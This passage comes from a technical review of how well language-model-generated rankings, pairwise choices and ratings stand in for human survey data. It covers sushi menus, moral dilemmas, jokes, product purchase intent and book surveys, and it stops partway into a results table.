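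The seller chooses the menu that would earn the most from the synthetic customers. The researchers divide what this menu earns from the real customers by what the best possible menu would earn from them. The result is the competitive ratio, and a ratio of 1 means that the menu chosen using the synthetic rankings earns as much as the best possible one.

The fruit example shows why variety matters. If the shop can stock two fruits, apples and bananas give all four people their first choice and earn 10 per person. In the copied sample, everybody ranks ABC and would take an apple, so the second fruit seems not to matter. A shop relying on that sample might choose apples and cherries, which earn 7.5 per person, a ratio of 0.75. In the swapped sample, every person's answer is wrong, but a shop relying on it would still choose apples and bananas.

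The average ratio depends on the sizes and budgets in the test. Baek and colleagues used three ways of setting sizes:

- All items have the same size.
- Each item has a random size between 0.8 and 1.2, with 100 different draws.
- Each item's size equals its popularity score, defined as what it would earn from the real customers if it were the only item on the menu.

For each of these, the budget was either two or five times the average item size, giving six average ratios in all.

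The worst-case ratio is the lowest that any choice of sizes and budget could produce. To find it, the researchers look for pairs of menus that the real and synthetic customers rank in opposite order, then check whether some set of sizes would force the seller to choose between the two. If one menu has only a single item that the other lacks, such sizes always exist. That item can fill the whole budget while the other menu's extra items are tiny, so no mixture of the two menus fits. If each menu has at least two items of its own, some mixture always fits, so the researchers use a linear program to check whether any sizes rule out every menu better than the two.

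The table shows how the comparison methods did. The last column is the mean of the six average ratios.

| Source of the decision | Worst-case ratio | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Random orderings | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 5 real people | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 15 real people | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 30 real people | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Popularity scores from all 600 people | 0.53 | 0.90 |

The synthetic rankings, without examples in the prompt, gave these worst-case and average ratios:

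| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.58 / 0.92 | 0.62 / 0.96 | 0.51 / 0.91 | 0.57 / 0.91 |
| One ranking, with persona | 0.44 / 0.98 | 0.38 / 0.84 | 0.51 / 0.93 | 0.47 / 0.88 |
| One ranking | 0.42 / 0.90 | 0.44 / 0.94 | 0.43 / 0.91 | 0.34 / 0.90 |
| Thirty rankings | 0.37 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.88 | 0.51 / 0.92 | 0.35 / 0.81 |

All of them have a better average ratio than random orderings. Five real people also do much better than random orderings on this ratio, though their Wasserstein distance is worse. Baek and colleagues conclude that distances between distributions can be a poor guide to the quality of decisions.

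The two measures conflict mostly on the random orderings, though. The score prompt has the best Wasserstein distance and the best worst-case ratio for every language model, although its ratio for Gemini is in a three-way tie. Among the four prompts without examples, a smaller distance generally goes with an equal or better worst-case ratio for GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral. GPT-5-mini is the exception, because its personas have the second-best distance and the lowest ratio.

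The average ratios also depend on fewer decisions than they seem to. When all items have the same size, or when size equals popularity, each budget creates just one problem. Picking the wrong second item can sharply lower a method's ratio for that problem. With items of equal size, GPT-5-mini's personas scored 0.96 when choosing five but 0.69 when choosing two, below the 0.71 for random orderings.

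### What it takes to beat popularity

The popularity method chooses the menu whose items have the highest total score. Using all 600 real rankings, it scored at least 0.96 in the four settings with equal or random sizes. Where size equals popularity and the budget is small, it scored 0.56, while the synthetic methods scored between 0.65 and 1.00. Baek and colleagues suggest that the synthetic rankings contain some information about how items interact, such as whether two items appeal to the same customers.

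The score prompt's results point to a simpler explanation. Its Plackett-Luce formula leaves out any link between tastes, yet it scored 0.75 to 0.89 in this setting without examples. The popularity method fails because it adds up items as if each customer could take all of them. Any method that simulates customers choosing a single item avoids that mistake, even without information about which tastes go together.

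### Whether personas led to the best decisions

Baek and colleagues write that persona prompts achieved the highest competitive ratios, which is largely right for GPT-4o. Personas without examples had the best result in five of the six average settings. However, the score prompt had a much better worst-case ratio, 0.58 against 0.44.

Results from the other three language models do not support the claim as a general rule. With GPT-5-mini, personas without examples had the lowest worst-case and average ratios of all eight methods. With Gemini, their average ratio was about the same as that of the best method, the 30-ranking prompt with examples. With Mistral, they came fourth on the average ratio and second on the worst case. A seller choosing one prompt for an untested language model would have better evidence for asking for scores.

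Baek and colleagues suggest that personas work because describing different people encourages a language model to cover the diversity of the population. Adding personas to the single-ranking prompt reduced the Wasserstein distance for GPT-5-mini (0.30 to 0.22), Gemini (0.31 to 0.24) and Mistral (0.28 to 0.23), but the average ratio rose only slightly for Gemini and fell for the other two. GPT-4o had the largest improvement in decisions, from 0.90 to 0.98, even though its Wasserstein distance became slightly worse, so greater variety does not explain the best result.

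The order of the methods also depends on what the seller earns. In another version of the test, earnings fall slowly at first, from 10 for a first choice to 9.9 for a second and 9.6 for a third, and reach 1.9 for a last choice, so the seller mainly needs to avoid giving customers something they dislike. Of the eight methods tested with GPT-5-mini, personas had the lowest worst-case ratio under the original earnings but the highest, 0.77, under these. Random orderings scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on the six averages, so the averages in this version can do little to distinguish good rankings from bad ones.

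### Why six real rankings did not always help

The six examples improved the Wasserstein distance in six of the 16 combinations of prompt and language model, left it unchanged in six and made it worse in four. They harmed decisions more often, lowering the worst-case ratio in 12 combinations and the average ratio in 11.

Gemini's average ratio fell the most. With the plain single-ranking prompt, it dropped from 0.91 to 0.76, close to the 0.72 for random orderings. With personas, it dropped from 0.93 to 0.79, but GPT-5-mini's ratio with personas rose from 0.84 to 0.90.

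One likely reason is that a language model may treat the preferences of six people as typical of everybody. With only five sets of examples, an unusual set would affect a fifth of the results. Another comparison suggests that the language models also used the examples badly. Using just five real rankings as the whole estimated population, without a language model, gave an average ratio of 0.89. Half of the 16 combinations with six examples did worse. A seller who has six real rankings should therefore compare the synthetic results with those from the six rankings alone.

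### Whether the language models had seen the survey

All these results could be misleading if the language models learned the answers in training. PrefLib links to Kamishima's website for the survey files because the licence forbids redistribution without permission. According to BayesMallows' documentation page *Sushi rankings*, a package for the statistical language R includes a table of all 5,000 ten-item rankings. The survey is also still used as a benchmark, and Shi split it into 4,000 rankings for training and 1,000 for testing.

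A language model might have memorised individual rankings, picked up summaries from research papers, or learned about Japanese tastes from unrelated sources. *Salmon Leads Conveyor-Belt Sushi Ranking for Fifteenth Consecutive Year*, for example, reports a consumer survey in which 47.7% of respondents said they often choose salmon at conveyor-belt restaurants, with lean tuna in second place. A seller hopes to use knowledge from unrelated sources, since it should also exist for products that no public survey covers.

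The results give little sign that the models recited individual rankings. If a model had answered the batch prompt with 30 memorised rankings, its Wasserstein distance should have been near the 0.19 for 30 real people, but the actual batches scored 0.25 or worse. If a model had memorised rankings together with the respondents' traits, the personas should also have matched their own people better than random people. This second point is weaker because the table in the R package contains no traits. Neither result rules out that the models used published summaries, which could improve the average order without improving the spread or the individual match.

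A direct test for memorisation would count the synthetic rankings that exactly match one in the survey. A random ordering has about a 1 in 740 chance of being one of the survey's 4,926 distinct orders. Synthetic rankings that reflect real preferences would match more often even without memorisation, since popular orders are more likely to be in the data, so the count needs a comparison, such as the number of matches among rankings drawn from a Plackett-Luce model fitted to the real ones.

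*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) shows how much such a control matters. The researchers gave two language models four versions of a location description and asked which one appeared word for word in a public dataset. Random guessing would pick the original 25% of the time. One model, Jev-1.14, picked it 28.6% of the time, but it also picked the original 30.6% of the time when the descriptions were unpublished. Its preference therefore came from features of the text, not from memory of the dataset. A similar quiz about sushi would have to include rankings from an unpublished survey, because a real person's ranking may look more plausible than an altered one.

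Another way to check for memorisation is to compare results on well-known and obscure data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports stronger signs of memorisation for two widely cited questionnaires, on personality and values, than for two less cited ones. Kamishima's ten-item list seems to be a more popular benchmark than the companion list of 100 kinds. If a language model did unusually well on the ten items but not on comparable items from the longer list, memorisation would be a more likely explanation.

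The cleanest evidence comes from answers that did not exist when the model was trained. *TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the results of food tastings, includes dairy winners announced on March 18, 2026, about a month after the two language models it tested were released. When the researchers checked whether the best model recognised products, it identified a specific one in 12.5% of pairs, but its predictions for those pairs were no more accurate than for the others.

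Tastes may have changed since Kamishima's survey, so a new sushi survey could provide a stronger test. If the average order had changed, a language model relying on the published data would tend to reproduce the old order, while a model with good general knowledge of current tastes should come closer to the new one. The prompt would have to omit the eating frequencies and other item descriptions from the original survey, since these could lead either model to the old answers.

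## Moral dilemmas and jokes: fitting several orderings to one model's choices

Researchers who sample a language model repeatedly hope that the differences between its answers resemble differences between people. But the answers could also differ because the model applies a single set of preferences inconsistently. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to distinguish these two explanations by asking seven language models to choose between two items at a time, many thousands of times. All seven are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them.

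The four tasks had 50 items each. One used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should hit. Each item was a kind of pedestrian, such as an athlete or a pregnant woman, sometimes combined with a crossing signal, and the model chose which of two pedestrians to sacrifice. In the second task, it chose the funnier of two jokes. In the other two, which were factual, it chose the US city with more people or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. The factual tasks are a useful control because each has one correct order, so differences in values should not affect the ranking.

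Fifty items make 1,225 pairs. Every model compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and under four wordings of the instructions. Two of the wordings assigned a role (a professional comedian, for the jokes). None described an ordinary person, so the study examined variation without persona conditioning.

### Choices that go in a circle

One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, sacrificed the male athlete rather than the male executive, the male executive rather than the old woman, and the old woman rather than the male athlete. Choices like these are intransitive, because no ranking of the three people agrees with all of them. A model with a single ranking would still produce a few such cycles if it made random errors, so Chawla and colleagues tested whether there were more cycles than those errors would produce.

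Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose an apple beats a banana in 70% of choices and the banana beats a cherry in 60%. If each choice depends only on the fruits' positions on a single scale, plus independent noise of the same kind for every fruit, the apple must beat the cherry at least 70% of the time, because it is further above the cherry than above the banana. Bradley-Terry predicts 78%. In general, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two shares. If the apple beat the cherry in only 55% of choices, the deficit would be 15 percentage points.

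The researchers sorted the items by Borda count, which is an item's average share of wins against all the others, and averaged the deficit over all 19,600 sets of three items. To find out how large a deficit would arise by chance, they fitted a curve in which an item's probability of winning can only rise with its lead in Borda count, then simulated 1,000 data sets from it. The curve can have any rising shape, so the test does not depend on the Bradley-Terry formula, although a lead in Borda count only approximates a lead on the underlying scale.

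The real deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. Pooling different wordings and orders could artificially create this result, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight conditions. The real deficit was still larger in every condition, for all 27 combinations they report.

These checks do not rule out the labels as a possible cause. The model answered with a letter, and according to the published algorithm, the researchers drew two random letters for each pair and kept them for all its comparisons. If a model tends to pick Q over D, for example, it would favour the item labelled Q under every wording and in both orders. This bias would look like a violation of strong stochastic transitivity. Drawing new letters for every comparison would have averaged it out.

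### The mixture model, term by term

Chawla and colleagues propose that the model's choices come from several orderings, each consistent in itself. They describe this with a mixture of Bradley-Terry models that also allows for coin flips. For every comparison, the formula first picks a component k, with probability πₖ. Within that component, item i beats item j with probability

pₖ(i over j) = αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × wᵢₖ/(wᵢₖ + wⱼₖ).

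Here wᵢₖ is the weight of item i in component k, and αₖ is the chance that the answer is a coin flip. The researchers included the coin flips because language models sometimes refuse to choose in hard moral cases or state that they are picking at random.

Suppose that component 1 accounts for 60% of choices, gives the apple three times the banana's weight and flips a coin 20% of the time. There the apple wins with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70. Component 2 accounts for the other 40%, gives the banana four times the apple's weight and never flips a coin, so the apple wins with probability 0.20. Overall, the apple wins 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 50% of the time. A model that always flipped a coin would give the same result for this pair, so only the pattern across many pairs can distinguish the two explanations.

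Sometimes even that pattern is not enough. If half the answers come from the ranking ABC and half from CBA, every pair splits evenly, as with coin flips. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that such cases are rare exceptions for two ordinary Bradley-Terry components and at least five items. Given exact probabilities for every pair, there is almost always just one solution. Their proof does not cover coin flips or the larger mixtures, of up to five components, that Chawla and colleagues fitted.

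The fitting method starts from an assumption that favours few components and adds more if the data support them. Because a component with a 1% share hardly matters, the researchers report an effective number of components,

exp(−π₁ ln π₁ − π₂ ln π₂ − …).

This equals 1 if one component has the whole share and 2 if two components have half each. The human Moral Machine choices split into components with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives 2.57.

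### How many orderings each model needed

The first number in each cell is the effective number of components. The second is the median excess deficit across the eight conditions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a fit that failed the researchers' convergence checks, so its number is unreliable.

| Source of the choices | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
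| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 / 7.8 | 1.64* / 2.4 | 2.99 / 1.7 | 4.08 / 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 / 2.6 | 2.00 / 1.2 | 2.18 / 1.7 | 1.99 / 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 / 8.6 | 1.00 / 2.8 | 1.00 / 2.4 | 1.00 / 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 / 3.3 | 3.12 / 1.1 | 1.00 / 1.1 | 1.00 / 3.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 / 9.2 | 3.49* / 5.8 | 4.86 / 6.3 | 1.00 / 7.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* / 3.9 | 1.88 / 3.8 | 3.03 / 3.0 | 4.48 / 5.5 |
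| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 / 8.6 | 1.00 / 1.7 | 1.11 / 0.0 | 2.97* / – |
| Humans | 2.57 / – | – | – | – |

Gemma 4 had a single ordering on the Moral Machine, favoring children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The largest human component is similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.68 (for two rankings, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The second human component is nearly the opposite, favoring doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 therefore shows the kind of concentration described earlier. A researcher who sampled it repeatedly in place of the human participants would reproduce the most common human ordering fairly well but miss the second, which accounts for 26% of human choices.

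A similar number of components does not mean similar preferences. Gemma 3's component count of 1.93 is closer to the human figure than Gemma 4's 1.00, but neither of its two main components resembles either of the two main human ones. The two Gemma models' average orders are almost unrelated (correlation 0.06).

On jokes, five of the seven models had more than one component. Gemma 4 had a single ordering for moral choices but about three for jokes, so a model's variety on one subject does not reliably predict its variety on another. Chawla and colleagues did not fit a mixture to human joke ratings, so their results don't show whether any of this variety resembles human differences in humour.

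Eight cells in the table are also a problem for the mixture explanation, because their effective number of components is 1.00 but their excess deficit is above zero. For OLMo on half-lives the excess is 7.7 points, among the largest in the study. A single Bradley-Terry component, with or without coin flips, always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. In these cells the test rejects a single ordering with independent noise, and fitting a mixture gives no better alternative. Something other than a few competing orderings must be causing these violations, and it may also contribute to violations in the other cells.

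### Prediction and recovery

More components can always fit the same data more closely, so Chawla and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted data they had not been fitted to. They hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the share of wins in the hidden pairs. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry model, both with and without coin flips. This is good evidence that some of the inconsistency follows a pattern that carries over between pairs. An effect of the letters assigned to one pair, for instance, could not help predict other pairs.

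The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute the difference to the fits for jokes and populations having nearly a single component. Their own estimates contradict this, since five models had at least 1.6 effective components on jokes and four had more than two on populations. In those cases the extra orderings added little to prediction, which weakens the case for treating them as separate sets of preferences.

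The researchers also created artificial choices from known mixtures of one, two, three and five components to test whether the method could recover them. It usually could, but it failed when there were many components with similar scores and when most answers were coin flips. With five components, it often estimated the scores of the smaller ones poorly. That casts doubt on the largest figure in the table, DeepSeek's 4.89 on the Moral Machine. The method allowed at most five components, so a figure this close to five means the fit used all of them almost equally, and recovery was weakest with that many. The 95% interval of 4.86 to 4.91 looks precise only because it was calculated on the assumption that the mixture model is correct.

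### Whether the orderings stand for people

Chawla and colleagues call their view a "parliament of thoughts". Language models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from feedback from many human raters, so one model could retain several perspectives. The researchers claim only that the choices look as if they came from several orderings.

The factual tasks show why components should not be read as groups of people. In DeepSeek-R1's largest component, Denver ranked 41st among the 50 cities, but in other components with a combined share of 41%, it ranked third. No group of Americans believes that Denver is nearly as large as New York. Chawla and colleagues attribute the components to pluralism of values in the moral task and to confusion about particular items in the factual ones. The fitting method cannot distinguish the two, so the moral components might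 also reflect confusion about particular items, such as an unusual pedestrian.

The mixture also differs from a population because a new component is drawn for every comparison, whereas a person who protects children in one dilemma is likely to protect them in the next. Even the human shares are shares of choices, not people, so the 26% for the second component could mean that about a quarter of the participants followed that ordering or that everybody followed it about a quarter of the time.

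*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the data used to fit a model. It can be the identity of the person choosing, the day of the week or the criterion used for judging. In Chawla and colleagues' mixtures, the wording and the order of the two items are hidden context because the researchers pooled all eight conditions before fitting. They found violations within each condition but did not count the components in each, so some components may represent the comedian's instructions or the first position in the prompt.

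A second experiment on moral choices suggests that pooling matters a great deal. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two acts was morally worse. The acts violated seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical safety. The researchers used six sets of acts, from most to least severe, and presented each in both orders, for a total of 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, which avoided sampling noise.

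Only 13 of the 60 sets were consistent with any mixture of orderings. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed the same test. Gemini passed even though none of its 12 separate sets had, so the averaging produced the apparent mixture.

Two features of this experiment limit its bearing on Chawla and colleagues' results. The test is all-or-nothing, so a set that barely misses counts the same as one that misses badly, and a mixture that fails could still be a useful approximation. The models also answered without reasoning first, unlike some of those Chawla and colleagues tested.

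### Other explanations for the cycles

A single fixed rule can produce a cycle if it uses different attributes for different pairs. For example, a rule might protect the younger person when the age gap is large, otherwise protect women over working-age men, and otherwise protect the person with the higher-status job. It would sacrifice the athlete rather than the executive (status), the executive rather than the old woman (sex), and the old woman rather than the athlete (age). This is the cycle in GPT-OSS's choices, and the rule would produce it every time.

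No mixture of orderings could reproduce the fixed rule's choices. Any ordering agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so under a mixture the probabilities of the three choices add up to at most 2. The fixed rule makes all three choices every time, so its probabilities add up to 3.

Correlated noise, which the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models rule out, is another possibility. Two chocolate bars share most of what makes chocolate appealing on a given day, so a small difference in quality can decide the choice between them. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* gives a formula that covers this case, in which the probability that x beats y depends on

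(u(x) − u(y))/d(x, y),

where u is an item's position on a single scale and d is how dissimilar the two items are.

Suppose A, B and C have positions 2, 1 and 0, A and B are very similar (d = 0.5), and C is unlike both (d = 2). A normal curve then gives A a 98% chance of being chosen over B, B a 69% chance over C, and A an 84% chance over C. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 98% for the last pair, so choices based on a single ordering can violate it. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) notes that the formula also covers some models in which people compare items attribute by attribute. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate correlated noise from several orderings.

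Some patterns do separate the explanations. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives two examples with the probabilities of A over B, B over C and A over C:

- With 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, one person could hold the ranking ABC and find A and C hard to compare. No mixture of orderings fits, because the probabilities around the cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2.
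- With 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, no single ranking fits, because the majority choices form a cycle. Three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produce exactly these numbers.

Si applied tests of this kind to human choices between snacks and judgments of image similarity, and found that differences between people explained the violations well. For language models, the evidence favours a single ranking that choices follow loosely over a mixture of rankings. In Wasson and colleagues' experiment, 36 of the 60 sets fitted one ranking in which the higher item wins at least half the time, nearly three times as many as fitted a mixture. Only eight fitted a ranking in which the higher item wins at least 90% of the time.

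### What a single ranking model recovers

Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to synthetic choices still gives a well-defined average order. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if every pair is equally common in the data, the model ranks the items by Borda count, whatever hidden context lies behind the choices. This order can differ from the most common one. If 60% of answers follow the order ABC and 40% follow BCA, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so the model ranks B first although most answers put A first.

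The result also depends on how often the researcher asked about each pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the fit gives the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the true pairwise probabilities, with more weight on the pairs that occur more often.

A single scale can predict the winner of most pairs. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), scales fitted to seven language models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. This is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' findings, because predicting that A beats C only requires ranking A above C. Testing the spread requires predicting whether A wins 60% or 95% of the time, which is harder.

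If the answers come from opposed orderings, as with the two camps in the fruit example, a single Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce model misrepresents their spread. Fitting a mixture to separate pairwise choices only partly fixes this, because the data don't show which choices came from the same ordering. Asking for a complete ranking in each call, as Baek and colleagues did with sushi, provides that information. If researchers also record the prompt wording and item order with each ranking, they can check whether the groups in a fitted mixture merely reflect different versions of the prompt.

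## Products, books and airports: numbers, free text or stated percentages

Companies that test new products usually show each person one product, ask how likely that person is to buy it on a scale from 1 to 5, and rank the products by average rating. Synthetic panels that answer such questions are now routine in commercial practice, according to *RealCompanion* (2026). A researcher can ask a language model for the rating itself, for a sentence that a second step turns into a rating, or for a stated distribution, which is the model's written estimate of what share of a group would give each answer.

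Surveys that collect separate ratings for each product record less than a ranking survey does. The ratings give an average order of the products and the spread of opinion about each one, but not how rankings vary from person to person. For example, if half of the respondents love one product and half love another, separate ratings don't show whether the two halves are the same people.

### Three ways to rate 57 products

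In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products. Each survey covered one product and had 150 to 400 US respondents, 9,300 in all. Seven of the nine authors work at PyMC Labs, a consultancy that publishes software for the method the paper recommends, and the other two work at Colgate-Palmolive, which makes personal care products. Both companies stand to gain if synthetic panels can replace paid ones.

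For every real respondent, the researchers gave GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash a persona with that person's known traits, such as age, gender, location and income. They showed it an image of the product description and asked how likely it was to buy the product. They compared three ways of getting a rating:

- **Direct rating.** The model answers with a single number from 1 to 5.
- **Follow-up rating.** The model answers briefly in its own words. A new call to the same model, with a prompt that describes it as a rating expert and gives examples, turns the text into a number.
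- **Semantic similarity rating.** The model answers in its own words, and a formula turns the text into a probability for each of the five ratings.

Semantic similarity rating works as follows:

1. The model writes a reply, such as "I'd probably buy it."
2. An embedding model converts the reply into a long list of numbers, which represents a direction in space. Texts with similar meanings get similar directions.
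3. The embedding model does the same for five anchor sentences, one for each rating, which run from a purchase being unlikely to its being likely.
4. The researchers compute the cosine similarity between the reply and each anchor, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.
5. They subtract the lowest of the five similarities from all five, then divide each result by the total so that the shares add up to 100%.
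6. They repeat this with six sets of anchors and average the six distributions.

If s₁ to s₅ are the similarities and s_min is the lowest of them, the share for rating r is

P(r) = (sᵣ − s_min)/[(s₁ − s_min) + … + (s₅ − s_min)].

With invented similarities, the calculation for one set of anchors looks like this:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the anchor | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
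| After subtracting 0.30 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Share | 0% | 7% | 21% | 38% | 34% |

The average rating is 4.0. Embeddings of opposite statements about buying something are still quite similar, so without the subtraction, the five shares in this example would all lie between 14% and 25%.

### How well each method did

Maier and colleagues used two measures of how well synthetic ratings matched real ones. For the ranking, they correlated the real and synthetic average ratings of the 57 products. The real averages are noisy and close together, so the team divided this correlation by the correlation between the average ratings of two random halves of the real respondents. A score of 100% means that the synthetic panel predicts one half's average ratings as well as the other half does.

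To measure how similar the answer distributions were, they compared the shares of real and synthetic answers at or below each point on the scale, took the largest gap, and subtracted it from 1. If 20% of real answers and 90% of synthetic ones are 3 or lower, and no other gap is larger, the similarity is 0.3.

| Method | Language model | Product ranking | Similarity of distributions | Average rating, with standard deviation across products |
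|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | GPT-4o | 82% | 0.26 | 2.96 ± 0.11 |
| Direct | Gemini | 80% | 0.39 | 3.17 ± 0.40 |
| Follow-up | GPT-4o | 85% | 0.72 | 3.67 ± 0.55 |
| Follow-up | Gemini | 92% | 0.59 | 3.33 ± 0.75 |
| Semantic similarity | GPT-4o | 90% | 0.88 | 3.77 ± 0.31 |
| Semantic similarity | Gemini | 91% | 0.80 | 3.51 ± 0.42 |
| Real respondents | – | – | – | 4.0 ± 0.1 |

When asked for a number, both models nearly always answered 3, while most people answered 4 or 5. The models' occasional 2s and 4s were still enough to put the products in roughly the right order. When given a text description instead of the image, GPT-4o ranked the products better with direct ratings than with semantic similarity rating (90% against 83%). A company that needs only the average order may therefore gain little from semantic similarity rating, whose clearest advantage is in the distributions of ratings.

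The same trade-off appeared when the researchers asked Gemini how relevant each product was. Follow-up ratings had the better ranking score (91% against 82%), and semantic similarity rating had the better distributions (0.81 against 0.62).

A ranking score of 90% is further from perfect than it sounds, because a synthetic panel could score above 100%. Maier and colleagues treat 100% as the maximum, but the second half of the real respondents has sampling noise that a synthetic panel could avoid. If the two halves correlate at 0.64, a noiseless measure of the products' true appeal would correlate with either half at 0.80, the square root of 0.64, which would give a score of 125% (0.80 / 0.64).

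The plain correlation for GPT-4o with semantic similarity rating was 0.72. If the product averages are normally distributed, this corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.5, so about a quarter of the product pairs are in the opposite order from the real surveys. Some of these reversals come from noise in the surveys.

The similarity of the distributions should also be interpreted with care, because part of the spread comes from the formula. If all 200 members of a panel wrote the same reply, the calculation above would still show 38% fours, 34% fives, 21% threes and 7% twos. That spread would reflect how ambiguous the reply is, whereas the spread in a real survey reflects differences between people. Similarly, the Plackett-Luce formula supplied the disagreement between people in the sushi scores.

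### Why removing the personas helped one match and harmed the other

Maier and colleagues repeated the Gemini experiment without any personal traits in the prompt. With semantic similarity rating, the similarity of the distributions rose from 0.80 to 0.91, but the ranking score fell from 91% to 16%, averaged over all six anchor sets as in the table above. They report a score of 50% in the main text, which is the result for the best anchor set.

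Both changes are possible because people gave nearly the same average rating to every product. Suppose they rate one toothpaste 4.1 and another 3.9. A synthetic panel that rates both 4.0 is off by only 0.1 on each, but its ratings don't show which one people prefer. A panel that rates them 3.8 and 3.2 gets the order right but is off by 0.3 and 0.7.

Without personas, Gemini behaved like the first panel, with an average of 3.94 and a standard deviation of only 0.08 across products. With personas, it rated the less attractive products lower and exaggerated the differences between them. A single fixed distribution for all 57 products might also have scored well on similarity, but the paper does not include that comparison.

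Maier and colleagues suggest that without a detailed persona, a language model rates everything positively and makes too little use of the product description. The embedding step seems to be a further cause. Their follow-up ratings of the same replies, written without personas, achieved a ranking score of 64%, so the replies must have contained a good deal of information about the products that the embedding step lost. This may be because embeddings also reflect topic and style, which can obscure small differences in enthusiasm when nearly every reply is positive.

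The personas may also have improved the ranking for a reason unrelated to the products. Each synthetic panel copied the people who had answered the corresponding survey. If one survey reached more people with money problems, its real and synthetic ratings would both tend to be lower, because both people and language models gave lower ratings when the respondent was short of money. Showing every product to the same set of personas would remove this effect.

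The researchers also trained a conventional statistical model on half of the surveys and tested it on the other half. It achieved a ranking score of 65% and a similarity of 0.80, compared with 88% and 0.88 for semantic similarity rating with GPT-4o. However, it was a weak baseline because it was trained on only 28 products and used only the respondents' traits and each idea's category, price tier and source, without the product descriptions.

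Maier and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs no training data, but they adjusted the anchor sentences by hand to suit these 57 surveys. They acknowledge that the anchors may work less well elsewhere. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the anchors before they see any human answers. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) uses six locked sets of anchors in a test of sunscreen ideas.

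All of these results come from comparing whole panels or subgroups, not individuals, although each synthetic consumer had the traits of one real person. A close match between individuals would be surprising, because demographic traits explain only about 1.5% of the variation in how similarly two people respond, according to a finding by Venkit and colleagues cited in *RealCompanion*.

### Asking for the percentages

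*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of getting a distribution of answers from a language model. The usual method at the time, which Santurkar and colleagues also used, was to read log-probabilities. Before a language model writes a word, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. If the answers are labelled A to D, the researcher reads the probabilities of those four letters. Repeatedly sampling one-letter answers would approach the same distribution after very many calls.

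The researchers also asked for 30 answers in a row, such as ABBBAABD, and for a stated distribution, such as 25% A, 20% B, 45% C and 10% D.

The first test of all three methods used a biased coin. The prompt gave the probability of heads, so the model did not have to estimate it. The log-probabilities for heads and tails were still far from the stated odds, but the written sequences and percentages were much closer.

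For the main test, the researchers used opinion polls from the United States and other countries, and they collected new data about books. In the book survey, 346 people each rated 26 books from a list of 235 that the *New York Times* had selected, using a scale of 1 to 4 for how likely they were to read each one. The researchers compared Democrats with Republicans and men with women.

The error is measured by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If 60% of people say yes and the model's figure is 80%, the distance is 0.2. On average across all the surveys, GPT-4's stated distributions were 0.23 from the human ones, its sequences of 30 answers were 0.28 away, and its log-probabilities were 0.55 away. Giving every answer the same share produced a distance of 0.36, which was more accurate than using the log-probabilities.

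For all five language models compared, the errors of the sequences were 9 to 44% larger than those of the stated distributions. Part of this gap is unavoidable because the sample is small. Even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average.

### What personas and examples added for books

The researchers tried three versions of each prompt. The first did not mention a group, the second asked how a group such as Democrats would answer, and the third also gave the group's real percentages for five similar questions. These few-shot examples contained far more human data than the six sushi rankings that Baek and colleagues used, because each percentage summarized many people's answers.

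The table gives the distance between the stated and human distributions, with the US opinion polls on the left and the books on the right.

| Language model | Polls: no group | Polls: persona | Polls: examples | Books: no group | Books: persona | Books: examples |
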